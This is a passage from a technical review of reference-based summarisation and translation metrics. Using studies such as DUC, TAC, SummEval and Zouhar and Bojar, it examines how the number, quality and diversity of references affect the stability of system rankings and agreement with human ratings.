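|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 3,003 sentences | 0.69 | about 0.74 |

Fifty sentences with four references each make 200 translations, and they came within 0.04 of a test set with 3,003. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, cite the earlier work as finding that 3,000 sentences with one reference can be comparable to 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven. The smaller sets need only 600 to 1,400 translations, so in this case adding references took fewer translations than adding sentences. Under the formula with b/a = 1.5, however, the gap between two systems would have about seven times as much variance on 200 sentences with seven references as on 3,000 sentences with one.

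A likely explanation is that much of BLEU's error with one reference is systematic. Bojar and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the words in a system's output do not match the reference even though they contain no error. If some systems choose correct but unmatched words more often than others, BLEU gives them lower scores on every sentence, and testing on 3,000 sentences only measures that penalty more precisely. BLEU counts a phrase that matches any reference, so extra references reduce the penalty itself, an effect the variance formula does not describe. This would also explain why four references still helped with 3,003 sentences, where random error should be small. However, the correlations for 50 sentences are noisy, and the extra references came from the German version of the test set, so the comparison also includes the effect of translating into Czech from a different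 language.

The advice to use one reference is therefore sound for a summarisation test set only to the extent that the metric treats systems alike when their wording or content departs from that reference. If scores are averaged over references, adding references from the same kind of writer does not remove a bias those references share, as the lead-sentence example showed. If a match with any reference counts, the added references change the expected score gap between systems, which can make the comparison more or less accurate.

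### The argument over the DUC 2003 scatterplot

Researchers at the time disagreed about whether NIST's practice of judging against one reference was defensible, and Nenkova and Passonneau thought it was not. In the main DUC 2003 task, four people wrote a summary for each of 30 document sets. One summary served as the reference, and an assessor scored the other three people's summaries and the systems' summaries against it. Nenkova and Passonneau plotted the scores of the human summaries for all 30 sets and found that they varied widely. Some human summaries scored around 0.1, while machine summaries could reach 0.5. They saw no consistent ranking of the people from one set to the next. They concluded that the scores could not be used to distinguish good human summarisers from bad ones, and that the method was not powerful enough to distinguish between systems.

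Lin redrew the plot with a letter for each of the ten assessors and made four objections.

- Each assessor had written summaries for only some of the sets. Their averages were never meant for comparison, and comparing them fairly would take 30 summaries from each person.
- Mixing the writers was deliberate, because it kept the results from depending on any one person's taste.
- The order was not random once one followed individuals. Assessor H scored higher than assessor J on all three sets they shared, and H was the best of the human summarisers on 8 of the 9 sets where H took part.
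- A plot of human summaries says nothing about whether the method can separate systems.

Lin admitted that the tally for assessor H needed a significance test, and a simple one supports him. If the three scored people were equally likely to come first on any set, the chance of a given person coming first on at least 8 of 9 sets would be 19/19,683, or about one in a thousand. Lin picked H out after seeing the data, but multiplying by ten to account for the ten assessors still gives a chance of only about one in a hundred.

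Scores for a single set can still mislead. In Lin's tally, the set about Philippine Airlines is one of three on which assessor I beat assessor J. The official scores, based on a reference written by H, were 0.30 for assessor I and 0.10 for assessor J. When Nenkova and Passonneau scored the same summaries with a pyramid of nine references, J got 0.63 and assessor I got 0.60, which they would count as a tie. J's summary went from clearly the worst of the four to nominally the best. The two scores come from different methods, so the number of references may not be the only cause of the change, but a reader who had only the official score would have badly misjudged J's summary.

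Harman and Over's data bear on both sides of the argument. For the 50-word summaries of DUC 2001, replacing one reference with another changed a summary's coverage score on a document set by an average of 48% of the higher score. In the DUC 2003 task with four references per set, a summary's highest and lowest scores differed by 69% on average. Yet the system rankings stayed fairly steady, as the previous section described. Harman and Over concluded that averages over dozens of document sets give comparatively constant rankings, but that scores for an individual set are unreliable.

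Some of the variation came from the judges. In DUC 2002, Harman and Over had three extra judges score the same summaries against the same reference, and the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by 48% on average. The range of three scores tends to be wider than the gap between two, so this doesn't mean that judges mattered as much as references had in 2001. ROUGE removes disagreement between judges as a source of error.

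So Nenkova and Passonneau were right about single document sets, but their claim about systems went further than a plot of human summaries could support. Lin was right that averages over many sets are informative, as were Harman and Over. But this doesn't show that averages can separate *similar* systems. In the TAC evaluations of 2008 to 2011, which had four references and 44 to 48 topics each, Owczarzak and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 and the Pyramid score agreed on the better of two systems in 89% of pairs. When the ROUGE-2 scores differed by less than 0.013, ROUGE-2 disagreed with the human evaluations about half the time. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many documents.

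### Ranking systems and judging single summaries

Advice on how many reference summaries to use seems contradictory. Harman and Over say one is enough, while van Halteren and Teufel say 30 to 40 are needed. Owczarzak and Dang contrast these positions at the start of their paper. The advice differs because the researchers were measuring different things.

Harman and Over wanted to know which *system* is better in general. The system-by-document interaction u is then an error, because it depends on which documents the test set happens to contain, and more documents reduce it. Van Halteren and Teufel wanted to know which *summary* of one text is better. If a system does well on that text, its summary really is better, so u is part of what they want to measure. The only error left is the reference part, b/k, and since there is only one text, only extra references can reduce it.

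The variances estimated from DUC 2003 in the previous section make the difference concrete. They were about 0.0007 for systems, 0.0019 for the system-by-document interaction and 0.0029 for the system-by-reference interaction, including inconsistent judging. They imply these reliabilities:

| References per document set | 1 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems over 30 document sets | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
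| Judging the systems' summaries of one set | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Using more than four references barely helps when ranking systems. Adding document sets would help more, since 100 sets with one reference each would reach 0.93, which is more than 30 sets could reach with unlimited references. When judging summaries of a single document set, one reference leaves more noise than signal, and it takes about ten to reach 0.90. The factoid studies needed more than ten to reach the same level, perhaps because most of their candidates were human summaries, which differ less in quality than the output of a dozen systems.

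The two pieces of advice also require similar amounts of writing. One reference for each of 30 document sets makes 30 references, and the writers' individual choices average out in a system's mean score just as they would if all 30 had summarised the same text.

Lin made the same distinction in his conclusion. He considered a single reference workable for comparing systems if there were enough texts, but thought that diagnosing errors in individual summaries would take several, and he named the Pyramid method as a good starting point. The distinction also affects how researchers test metrics. If the reliability of the scores on each document is 0.47, even a metric with no other fault can reach a summary-level correlation with perfect human ratings of only about √0.47, or 0.69. Averaging over 10,000 documents makes the estimate of that correlation very precise but doesn't raise it. Using four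 references raises the limit to about 0.88.

Zouhar and Bojar found the same need for references when they judged individual translations. They averaged each metric over several references and correlated it with human scores sentence by sentence. The correlations improved up to about seven references, after which further gains were negligible.

Researchers who collect ratings, such as labels for a sentence or judgements of an answer, also choose between more items and more ratings per item, and the better choice depends on what they want to know. According to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the organisers of a 2024 shared evaluation of question-answering systems could not check every source that an answer cited, so they checked only the first source for each sentence in order to cover more topics. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets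 for labelling three collections of dialogue, and in all 15, spreading the labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer. But comparing a model with the whole range of human answers to each item requires several answers per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than ten responses per item, and that metrics sensitive to the full spread of responses gained most from additional responses.

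## What extra references do for different metrics

The value of an extra reference also depends on the metric. Meaning-based metrics should need fewer references than ROUGE because they should be less sensitive to a reference's wording. In the fullest test of this, Casola and colleagues found that whether they do depends a good deal on which systems are being ranked.

### One reference, drawn a hundred times

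The study uses three datasets in which people wrote several references for each document:

| Dataset | Documents | References per document | Average length in tokens (roughly words) | Systems ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 43 | 16 older systems and 4 language models |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 52 | 4 language models |
| DUC 2004, very short summaries | 489 news articles | 4 for most | 12 | 4 language models |

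The first dataset comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) and draws on the CNN/DailyMail test set. It contains summaries from 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019, with people's ratings of each. The references for each article are its published highlights and ten summaries by crowd workers. The GUMSum writers each wrote a single sentence under guidelines that differ by genre. The DUC 2004 references have at most 75 characters and may be lists of keywords. Casola and colleagues added to these one summary per document from each of four 2024 language models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o).

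They then measured rank stability for each k, with 100 random draws of k references per document. These are the average Kendall coefficients for k = 1:

| Metric | SummEval, all 20 | SummEval, 16 older systems | SummEval, 4 language models | GUMSum, 4 | DUC 2004, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
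| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Twenty systems form 190 pairs. A coefficient of 0.51 means that about 47 of those pairs change order between two draws of references, while BLEURT's 0.86 means that about 13 do. Many of the swapped pairs are probably near-ties, which the Pyramid researchers would not have counted as changes.

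With one reference, the average and maximum rules give identical ROUGE scores, but the study reports separate draws for each rule. Differences between the two sets of coefficients therefore show how much the draw affects the results. On SummEval, the two sets agree to within 0.01. On GUMSum, ROUGE-2's coefficient was 0.42 in one set and 0.35 in the other, so a gap of less than about 0.1 between two metrics in that column may be due to chance.

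The first column supports the expectation. METEOR is much steadier than ROUGE and BLEU, and so are BERTScore and BLEURT. But the 20 systems come from two generations, and 64 of the 190 pairs set a language model against an older system. Since the coefficient for all 20 is a weighted mean over the kinds of pair, one can work out how steadily each metric orders those 64. For BERTScore,

$$\frac{190 \times 0.79 - 120 \times 0.68 - 6 \times 0.62}{64} \approx 1.01$$

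A coefficient cannot exceed 1, so the excess must come from rounding. BERTScore put the language models on the same side of the older systems in practically every draw. The same calculation gives 1.00 for BLEURT, 0.74 for METEOR and 0.56 for ROUGE-1. Part of BERTScore's lead over ROUGE on SummEval therefore comes from the easy task of telling old systems from new ones.

Among the four language models alone, the lead disappears. BERTScore gets 0.62, METEOR 0.60, and ROUGE-1 and BLEU 0.59 each. Only BLEURT remains clearly ahead. This test is coarse because four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.67. The standard deviations in this column are about 0.3. Still, researchers today are more likely to compare four similar language models than a language model with a system from 2018.

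### Stability depends on how far apart the systems are

The order of the metrics nearly reverses on DUC 2004. ROUGE-1 is almost perfectly stable, while BERTScore has the lowest coefficient of the seven. Casola and colleagues suspect that rankings on this dataset are steady because the summaries are so short, but two other causes seem at least as likely.

The stability of the system ranking depends on the number of documents and the size of the gaps between systems. The reference part of the variance, b/(kn), is inversely proportional to the number of documents, and DUC 2004 has ten times as many as GUMSum. The gaps also differ between datasets. With all references in use, the four language models' ROUGE-1 scores run from 37.4 to 47.7 on DUC 2004, but only from 35.9 to 37.5 on SummEval. On DUC 2004, two pairs of models nearly tie on BERTScore, one at 89.87 and 89.96 and the other at 91.15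 and 91.27. If the order within each of these pairs were random and the remaining four pairs never changed order, the average coefficient would be 4/6, or 0.67, and the observed value is 0.71. On GUMSum, all four BERTScore averages lie between 90.17 and 90.40, and the coefficient is 0.17.

So low stability can mean that the references add a lot of noise, or that the systems hardly differ under that metric. In the second case the metric may not be at fault, since a fair measure should rank two equally good systems at random. How much people's summaries differ does not determine stability either. By the study's measures, the DUC 2004 references are among the least alike of the three datasets, yet DUC 2004's rankings are the most stable.

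Casola and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with one reference always use metrics based on trained models, with METEOR as a substitute that needs less compute. The SummEval results for 20 systems support this, but the DUC 2004 results do not. The GUMSum results support it for BLEURT but hardly for BERTScore.

Scores for single documents vary much more than these averages. The study also scored each person's summary against the other people's summaries of the same document. On SummEval, under the maximum rule, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the eleven people were about 35 points apart on average. Scores for the systems' summaries of one article spanned less than 20 points, and scores for the four language models spanned much less. As the paper notes, each person's summary was scored against a slightly different set of references, so the ranges are not strictly comparable.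 They also reflect how differently people write, which is only indirect evidence of how often a ranking would flip.

### More references, and how much of the gain is real

Rankings generally became steadier as k grew, but faster for some metrics than others. On SummEval, ROUGE with the maximum rule needed 5 to 10 references per article to match the stability of BERTScore with one. Averaging worked better than taking the maximum, especially with many references, as expected from its lower variance. With more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was steadier than BERTScore on SummEval, and averaged ROUGE-2 was the second steadiest metric on GUMSum. According to the paper, BLEURT and METEOR didn't need extra references, though METEOR's 0.56 on GUMSum is steady only relative to other metrics.

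The comparison between ROUGE-L and BERTScore is not quite even, because BERTScore was always computed as the highest score across references. Some of ROUGE-L's advantage may therefore come from averaging, and BERTScore might also have improved if its scores had been averaged.

Overlap between the draws is a larger problem. Two draws of k references from a document's pool of N share k²/N references on average. With 11 references per article, two draws of five share 2.3 and two draws of ten share 9.1. When k equals N, both draws contain the same references, so every metric is perfectly stable by construction.

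For averaged scores, one can estimate how much this flatters the results. The mean of k fresh references has a reference variance of b/k. If the k come without repeats from a pool of N, the mean varies around the pool's own average with a variance of only

$$\frac{b}{k}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

Setting this equal to b/k′ shows how many fresh references would give the same apparent steadiness:

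$$k' = \frac{kN}{N-k}$$

| References drawn | SummEval (N = 11) | GUMSum (N = 5) | DUC 2004 (N = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 20 | unlimited |
| 5 | 9.2 | unlimited | – |
| 10 | 110 | – | – |

Scores based on five references drawn from SummEval's eleven look as stable as scores based on nine new references, because repeated draws overlap. The finding that ROUGE needs 5 to 10 references to match BERTScore therefore probably underestimates how many ROUGE needs. The formula is not exact when a metric takes the highest score across references, but overlap also makes those scores look more stable than they are. The single-reference coefficients are much more reliable, at least on SummEval, where two draws seldom pick the same reference.

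Disjoint sets, in which no reference is used for both rankings, avoid the problem, and Owczarzak and Dang used them on TAC 2008. SummEval has enough references for disjoint sets of up to five, while GUMSum and DUC 2004 would allow no more than two per set. Even disjoint sets would not show how much the results depend on the choice of documents, because all 100 rankings here use the same documents and outputs.

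### Steady metrics and people's ratings

BLEURT had the most stable rankings on SummEval, but with one reference it agreed less with human ratings of individual summaries than ROUGE did. It overtook the word-matching metrics only when Casola and colleagues gave it more references.

On GUMSum, three master's students in computational linguistics rated the four language models' summaries and the five human references. With all references, BLEURT ranked GPT-4o first. The students gave GPT-4o the highest marks for factual consistency but the lowest for relevance and coherence. The differences in relevance were small (4.07 to 4.26 on a five-point scale) and may be partly noise. These ratings give little evidence that BLEURT's stable ranking was correct.

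METEOR's steadiness may come partly from summary length. The version in the study gives recall nine times the weight of precision, which favours long summaries, and a system's summaries stay the same length whichever references one draws. In the scores Fabbri and colleagues published for systems from 2017 to 2019, the two systems with the longest summaries, about 115 and 100 words, have the two highest METEOR averages. This evidence is circumstantial, since long summaries may also contain more of what people want.

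Several studies rely on the SummEval ratings. Three people who had written papers on summarisation and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts agreed poorly at first, with a coefficient of 0.41. In a second round, they saw one another's scores and reconsidered those on which they differed most, and the coefficient rose to 0.71. SummEval acknowledges that seeing the scores may have made the experts' ratings converge. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'.

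Casola and colleagues found that each added reference improved the metrics' correlation with expert ratings of single summaries on SummEval. On GUMSum, extra references had no effect or made the correlation slightly worse. They may have had little to improve there, because the four language models scored as well as or better than the human references, which left most ratings near the top of the scale. The sample is also small, with fewer than 200 summaries from 48 documents and four systems. Resemblance to a reference may also stop indicating quality once the candidates are as good as the references. The GUMSum data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

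### Why studies disagree about the gain

*QuestEval* (2021) reports that cutting SummEval's references from 11 to one lowers ROUGE-1's correlation with the ratings of single summaries from 0.22 to 0.12, averaged over the four qualities. BERTScore's correlation falls from 0.23 to 0.12, and BLEU's falls most, from 0.22 to 0.07.

A rough calculation helps to compare this with other datasets. Suppose that extra references only average out random noise. A metric's correlation with ratings is then proportional to the square root of its reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula says how reliability grows with k. If r₁ and r_k are the correlations with one and with k references, and ρ is the reliability of a score based on one reference, then

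$$\left(\frac{r_k}{r_1}\right)^2 = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Solving for ρ shows how noisy one reference must be to explain the observed gain. The SummEval rows use the figures above. The TAC 2008 rows come from *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020), which drew one to four of the four references 30 times and correlated the scores with assessors' ratings of individual summaries.

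| Ratings | Metric | References | Gain in correlation | Implied reliability with one reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | ROUGE-1 | 1 to 11 | 88% | 0.21 |
| SummEval | ROUGE-L | 1 to 11 | 125% | 0.12 |
| SummEval | BERTScore | 1 to 11 | 96% | 0.19 |
| SummEval | BLEU | 1 to 11 | 200% | 0.02 |
| TAC 2008 | ROUGE | 1 to 4 | 18% | 0.62 |
| TAC 2008 | Pyramid | 1 to 4 | 19% | 0.61 |
| TAC 2008 | QAEval | 1 to 4 | 49% | 0.27 |

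ROUGE's scores against one reference were apparently three times as reliable on TAC 2008 as on SummEval. Much of the difference comes from the candidate summaries. The 58 systems of TAC 2008 ranged from very poor to fairly good, so any reference would reveal large differences, while most of the SummEval systems were trained on the same news data and produced similar summaries. The estimate for ROUGE-1 on SummEval also implies that unlimited references would raise its correlation with the ratings only to about 0.26, and eleven already give 0.22. The rest of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the metric or from noise in the ratings.

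BLEU's implied reliability of 0.02 is implausibly low. Extra references probably also reduce its penalty for good wording that the first reference lacks, as they seem to do in translation. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) likewise reports the largest gains for word-matching metrics. It also reports that references written by a language model raised ten of twelve ROUGE correlations on SummEval.

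QAEval, the metric that Deutsch and colleagues proposed, gained much more from extra references than ROUGE did on the same summaries. It turns the noun phrases of a reference into about 29 questions, such as "What has been attacked in Baghdad?", and a question-answering model tries to answer them from the candidate summary. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the references. The model makes many mistakes, particularly in recognising when a summary does not contain an answer. Four references supply about 110 questions, which averages out the model's errors as well as differences between reference writers. Some of the 49% gain therefore comes from reducing the metric's own noise.

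Extra references did little for rankings of systems. On TAC 2008, most system-level correlations were about the same with one reference as with four, though QAEval's rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and that of APES, an earlier question-based metric, rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Averaging over 48 topics had already removed most of the reference noise. On SummEval, more references may not have helped ROUGE's system-level correlation. With only the published highlights as the reference, Deutsch and colleagues report Kendall coefficients with the experts' relevance ratings of 0.50 for ROUGE-1, 0.43 for ROUGE-2 and 0.32 for ROUGE-L. With 11 references, Fabbri and colleagues report 0.41, 0.29 and 0.24. These results don't show that extra references did harm, because the two papers may have used different ROUGE settings, and with 16 systems a coefficient has to reach about 0.36 to differ significantly from zero.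 But Casola and colleagues also found that system-level correlations under the maximum rule did not improve with more references, most clearly for consistency.

Single-reference correlations on SummEval also differ between papers. *QuestEval* reports a correlation of 0.19 between ROUGE-1 and the relevance of single summaries, while Deutsch and colleagues report 0.28. The difference must come from the choice of reference, the software or the way of averaging over articles, and any of these would change the apparent gain from adding references.

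Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, found that using fewer than four references barely changed any metric's correlation with human ratings. They hired writers to answer questions about 100 science-fiction stories, with five questions per story and four reference summaries per question. The references average 237 words, far longer than those in SummEval. For 100 of the questions, three raters scored summaries by two systems and one person on a scale from 1 to 100.

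Wang and colleagues explain this by the small gap between a candidate's average score over the references and its best one (37.9 and 41.5 on ROUGE-1 for the better system). That explanation is incomplete. If taking the maximum raised every summary's score by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same however large the increase. The correlation depends on whether a different reference changes the order of the summaries.

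The ratings offer a better explanation. The person's summaries had an average rating of 91, while the two systems' averaged 18 and 28, a difference so large that any reference would reveal it. ROUGE-1 correlated with the ratings at 0.63 across all summaries but at −0.07 among the systems' summaries alone, so extra references had no agreement to strengthen there. The length of the references may also matter, since a writer with 237 words has to leave out less.

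*Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports a decline. The study used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 13 systems, with five crowd ratings per summary. ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with relevance was 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five and 0.05 with ten. For systems that copy sentences from the article, the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and then 0.06. Casola and colleagues trace SummEval's ten crowd-written references to this same study, so poor references cannot easily explain why one analysis found a loss and the other a doubling. The difference in raters can explain it. SummEval's gains come from expert ratings, while crowd ratings of the same kind of summary had almost no relation to the experts', and adding references cannot bring a metric closer to ratings that contain little signal.

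### Can a better metric replace references?

With a single reference, even a metric that recognised every paraphrase would depend on what the reference's writer chose to include. In the pyramid for the Philippine Airlines articles, on average nearly four of the 16 or so content units in a reference are facts that only its own writer mentioned. Such a metric would give each of these facts the same credit as each of the two that all four writers mentioned. It would also give no credit for one or two of the six facts that three of the four writers included.

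Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, built a metric that comes close to this thought experiment. People extract the content units from the references once, and a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another then judges whether each candidate contains each unit. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j\,f(u_j, s)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

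where u_j is a content unit, s is the candidate, f is the model's estimate that s contains u_j, and w_j is the number of references that contain the unit. On a single-reference benchmark every w_j is 1. However good the model becomes, the formula then has no information about which facts matter more.

The TAC 2008 figures support this reasoning. In the Pyramid method, human annotators compare meanings, so wording should matter very little. Yet the Pyramid score's correlation with the ratings of single summaries rose by 19% when the number of references went from one to four, about as much as ROUGE's. If ROUGE depended on its reference mostly because of wording, it should have gained far more than the Pyramid score.

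For a metric with a weak matcher, improving the matcher may help more than collecting references. On ten TAC 2008 topics with two references each, Deutsch and colleagues had people answer QAEval's questions and check the answers, replacing its automatic methods. The correlation for single summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58, close to the Pyramid score's 0.63 on the same topics. The differences are not statistically significant with only four systems, but the improvement is larger than the 0.15 that QAEval gained from three extra references on the full data.

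Another option is to do without references. The metric in *QuestEval* generates questions from both the source article and the candidate, and checks whether the two texts give the same answers. Its correlation with SummEval's ratings averages 0.34, against 0.23 for BERTScore with 11 references. Most of that advantage comes from factual consistency (0.42 against 0.20), for which the source is a better comparison than references. On relevance, which depends on selection, the margin over ROUGE-1 with 11 references is much smaller, at 0.39 against 0.36. The metric still depends on human references indirectly, because its weighting of questions is learned from the summaries in the CNN/DailyMail training set. Without that weighting, the correlation with relevance drops only to 0.38, so the training summaries contribute little here. A reader who wants something other than what the source makes prominent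 would need a different weighting.

Language models now often act as judges that rate a summary directly. In the papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed, 66% of the uses of such judges involved no reference, so the study excluded them. Without a reference, the scores no longer depend on who wrote it. They still depend on what the model treats as important in the text, though, and a consistent leaning there would bias the scores just as a habit shared by all references does.

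A judge given one reference gets one person's selection of content, including that person's quirks. Several references would also contain the information in the Pyramid weights. With few changes, the design of Casola and colleagues could test whether judges use that information. One judge would evaluate the same summaries with no reference, with one reference and with several, and the references would come from disjoint sets. The experiment would then compare both the stability of the rankings and their agreement with expert ratings across these conditions.

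## How a reference set is built, and what its quality and diversity change

The formulas for reference error assume that references are drawn from a population of competent writers. Whoever builds a test set chooses that population. NIST used its own assessors, CNN/DailyMail and XSum use text from news sites, and other researchers have paid crowd workers or freelance writers, or used a language model. These sources differ in price and in the habits their references share.

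### Who writes the references, and at what price

NIST's assessors were trained and had a fixed task, which *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard* (Louis and Nenkova, 2013) describes for TAC 2009. Each topic came with ten news articles and a request, such as to describe the production and launch of the Airbus A380, and summaries could have at most 100 words. Each topic had four references, so several people had to read the same ten articles. Louis and Nenkova cite an estimate that evaluating two systems by such methods, including the manual comparison, takes at least 17.5 hours. The fixed length also introduces a bias, because TAC scored recall. A system that met the request in 60 words would tend to match less of a 100-word reference than one that used all 100, even if readers had no use for the other 40.

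References from news sites cost almost nothing, because journalists had already written them for another purpose. CNN and the Daily Mail publish bullet-point highlights with their articles, and XSum takes the bold sentence that opens a BBC article. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate both kinds of reference alongside summaries by language models, and the raters preferred most of the systems to the references. One reference begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store" and names the maker, Hermes, only in its last sentence. XSum removes the bold sentence from the article, so a fact that appears only there has no support in the text a system receives. This may partly explain why 76.9% of XSum's references contain at least one unsupported word, a finding cited by Gigant, Guinaudeau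 and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*.

To get better references, Zhang and colleagues recruited six freelance writers through a qualification round. They asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a news email. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes to write and paid $4, so three references for each of 100 articles cost about $1,200. At the same rate, one new reference for each of the 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set would cost about $46,000 and take at least 2,300 hours.

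| Summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail highlights | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| XSum opening sentences | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Freelance writers, both datasets | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model, both datasets | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

All six freelancers also paraphrased heavily without being told to. The passages they copied from the article averaged about two words, compared with twelve for Instruct Davinci. Readers preferred the two styles equally often, but a word-matching metric that uses the freelancers' references gives a low score to a well-chosen sentence copied whole.

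Crowd workers wrote most of SummEval's references. At the $15 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their raters, a 12-minute summary from a crowd worker would cost $3, only slightly less than one from a freelancer. Most evidence about crowd workers concerns how they judge summaries rather than how they write them. According to Louis and Nenkova, crowd judges of TAC summaries gave high scores to a baseline that copied the opening of an article, which NIST's experts had ranked low, and the judge's identity affected the scores more than any other factor. Louis and Nenkova suspect that writing references would be even harder for non-experts. But people don't always write the way they judge. One of the freelancers paraphrased heavily when writing but preferred the more copied summaries 57% of the time.

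### What poor references do to a metric

Zhang and colleagues tested what the scraped references do to ROUGE-L by correlating its system-level scores with their raters' judgements. These are Kendall coefficients:

| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| XSum | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

On XSum, where the references are coherent but often unfaithful, ROUGE-L correlates positively with human ratings of coherence and slightly negatively with human ratings of faithfulness. A system can raise its score by learning to add unsupported details. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, the model's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Two systems trained on the dataset scored below 0.6 for faithfulness. When the researchers replaced the XSum references with the freelancers' summaries, the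 correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became clearly positive. They describe this as an initial study, and it covers only one metric and one quality.

The references for CNN/DailyMail are better, but ROUGE-L still ranked systems trained on that dataset above language models that people preferred. This ranking reflects systematic reference bias, because the trained systems have learned the style of the reference highlights.

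To lower reference quality, Gigant and colleagues replaced a growing share of the references with three random sentences from the source document. They then measured the system-level correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of relevance, averaged over 20 random draws. The correlation weakened as they replaced more references. In other versions of the test, they used the first or last three sentences of the document instead.

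References made of random sentences should favour no system, so if they make up a share p of the set, the expected gap between two systems shrinks to about 1 − p times its original size. If the variance stays the same, detecting the gap then takes 1/(1 − p)² times as many documents, or four times as many when half the references are bad. References made from a document's opening sentences also favour systems that copy the opening, and extra documents would not correct that bias. Two of the datasets in the experiment have human ratings for only 18 long documents each, so random damage had little chance to average out.

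Gigant and colleagues address this with a metric that needs no reference, so damaged references cannot affect it. It measures how many of the source's distinctive word fragments a summary contains, with a penalty for length. Mixing it with ROUGE-1 made ROUGE-1 more robust to damaged references. Even with intact references, the mixture raised the system-level correlation on SummEval from 0.59 to 0.80. On government reports, however, it lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.85, so mixing can make the scores less reliable where the references are already good.

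### Quality or quantity

A fixed budget can pay for better references or for more of them. Zouhar and Bojar compared these options using four Czech translations of the same English news sentences. Two came from standard agencies (R1 and R2), one from a high-quality agency (R3), and one from academics who study translation (R4). They set the price of a sentence at 1 unit for R1 and R2, 2 for R3, and 3 for R4. The correlations are Kendall coefficients between metric scores and human ratings of single sentences, averaged over six metrics. When there are several references, each metric's score is the average of its scores against each one.

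| References for each sentence | Price | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0.129 |
| R2 | 1 | 0.141 |
| R1 and R2 | 2 | 0.145 |
| R3 | 2 | 0.154 |
| R4 | 3 | 0.147 |
| R2 and R3 | 3 | 0.166 |
| R3 and R4 | 5 | 0.159 |
| All four | 7 | 0.166 |

The most expensive translation was not the most useful reference. The academics who produced it had restructured sentences to read naturally in Czech, so the metrics could match less of the systems' more literal output. For the same price, one good translation was more useful than two cheap ones, but a cheap one and a good one together were as useful as all four translations.

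Zouhar and Bojar also wrote a program to divide a budget for references among sentences. It starts with the cheapest reference for every sentence, then repeatedly adds a reference for some sentence or replaces one with a better one. At two or three times the minimum budget, upgrading some sentences worked better than buying a second reference for all of them. With more money, several references per sentence became worthwhile. Mixing sources did no harm in itself. When some sentences had a reference from a poor source and the rest from a good one, the metrics' performance was between the levels for the two sources, roughly in proportion to the mix.

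Editing can also improve the quality of the translations. When laypeople edited them, the correlations rose by 0.011 to 0.019 for all four sets. Professional editing raised the correlation by 0.025 for the cheapest set but by only 0.002 for the academics' translations.

Several of these results may not carry over to summaries. A second translator mostly adds different wording, while a second summariser also adds a different choice of facts, so extra references should help more for summaries than for translations. Editing should help less, because an editor will usually improve a summary's sentences but keep its selection of facts. Reference quality also varies more in summarisation. Even the cheapest translations came from a commercial agency, whereas XSum's references were never meant to summarise the text that systems receive, so replacing them would probably help more than any upgrade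 in the Czech data.

The study also measures agreement on single sentences, because the dataset was too small for comparing systems. In a ranking over thousands of articles, random reference error is already small, which favours spending on better references. But the problem with the academics' translations probably also applies to summaries, because the freelancers' free paraphrases pose the same difficulty for ROUGE.

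### Similar references add little

Whatever their quality, references are worth more when they differ from each other. Under average scoring, k independent references reduce the reference part of the variance, b, to b/k. Now suppose that the references for one document resemble each other, so that a system which happens to suit one tends to suit the others. If ρ is the correlation between these effects for any two references, the variance falls only to

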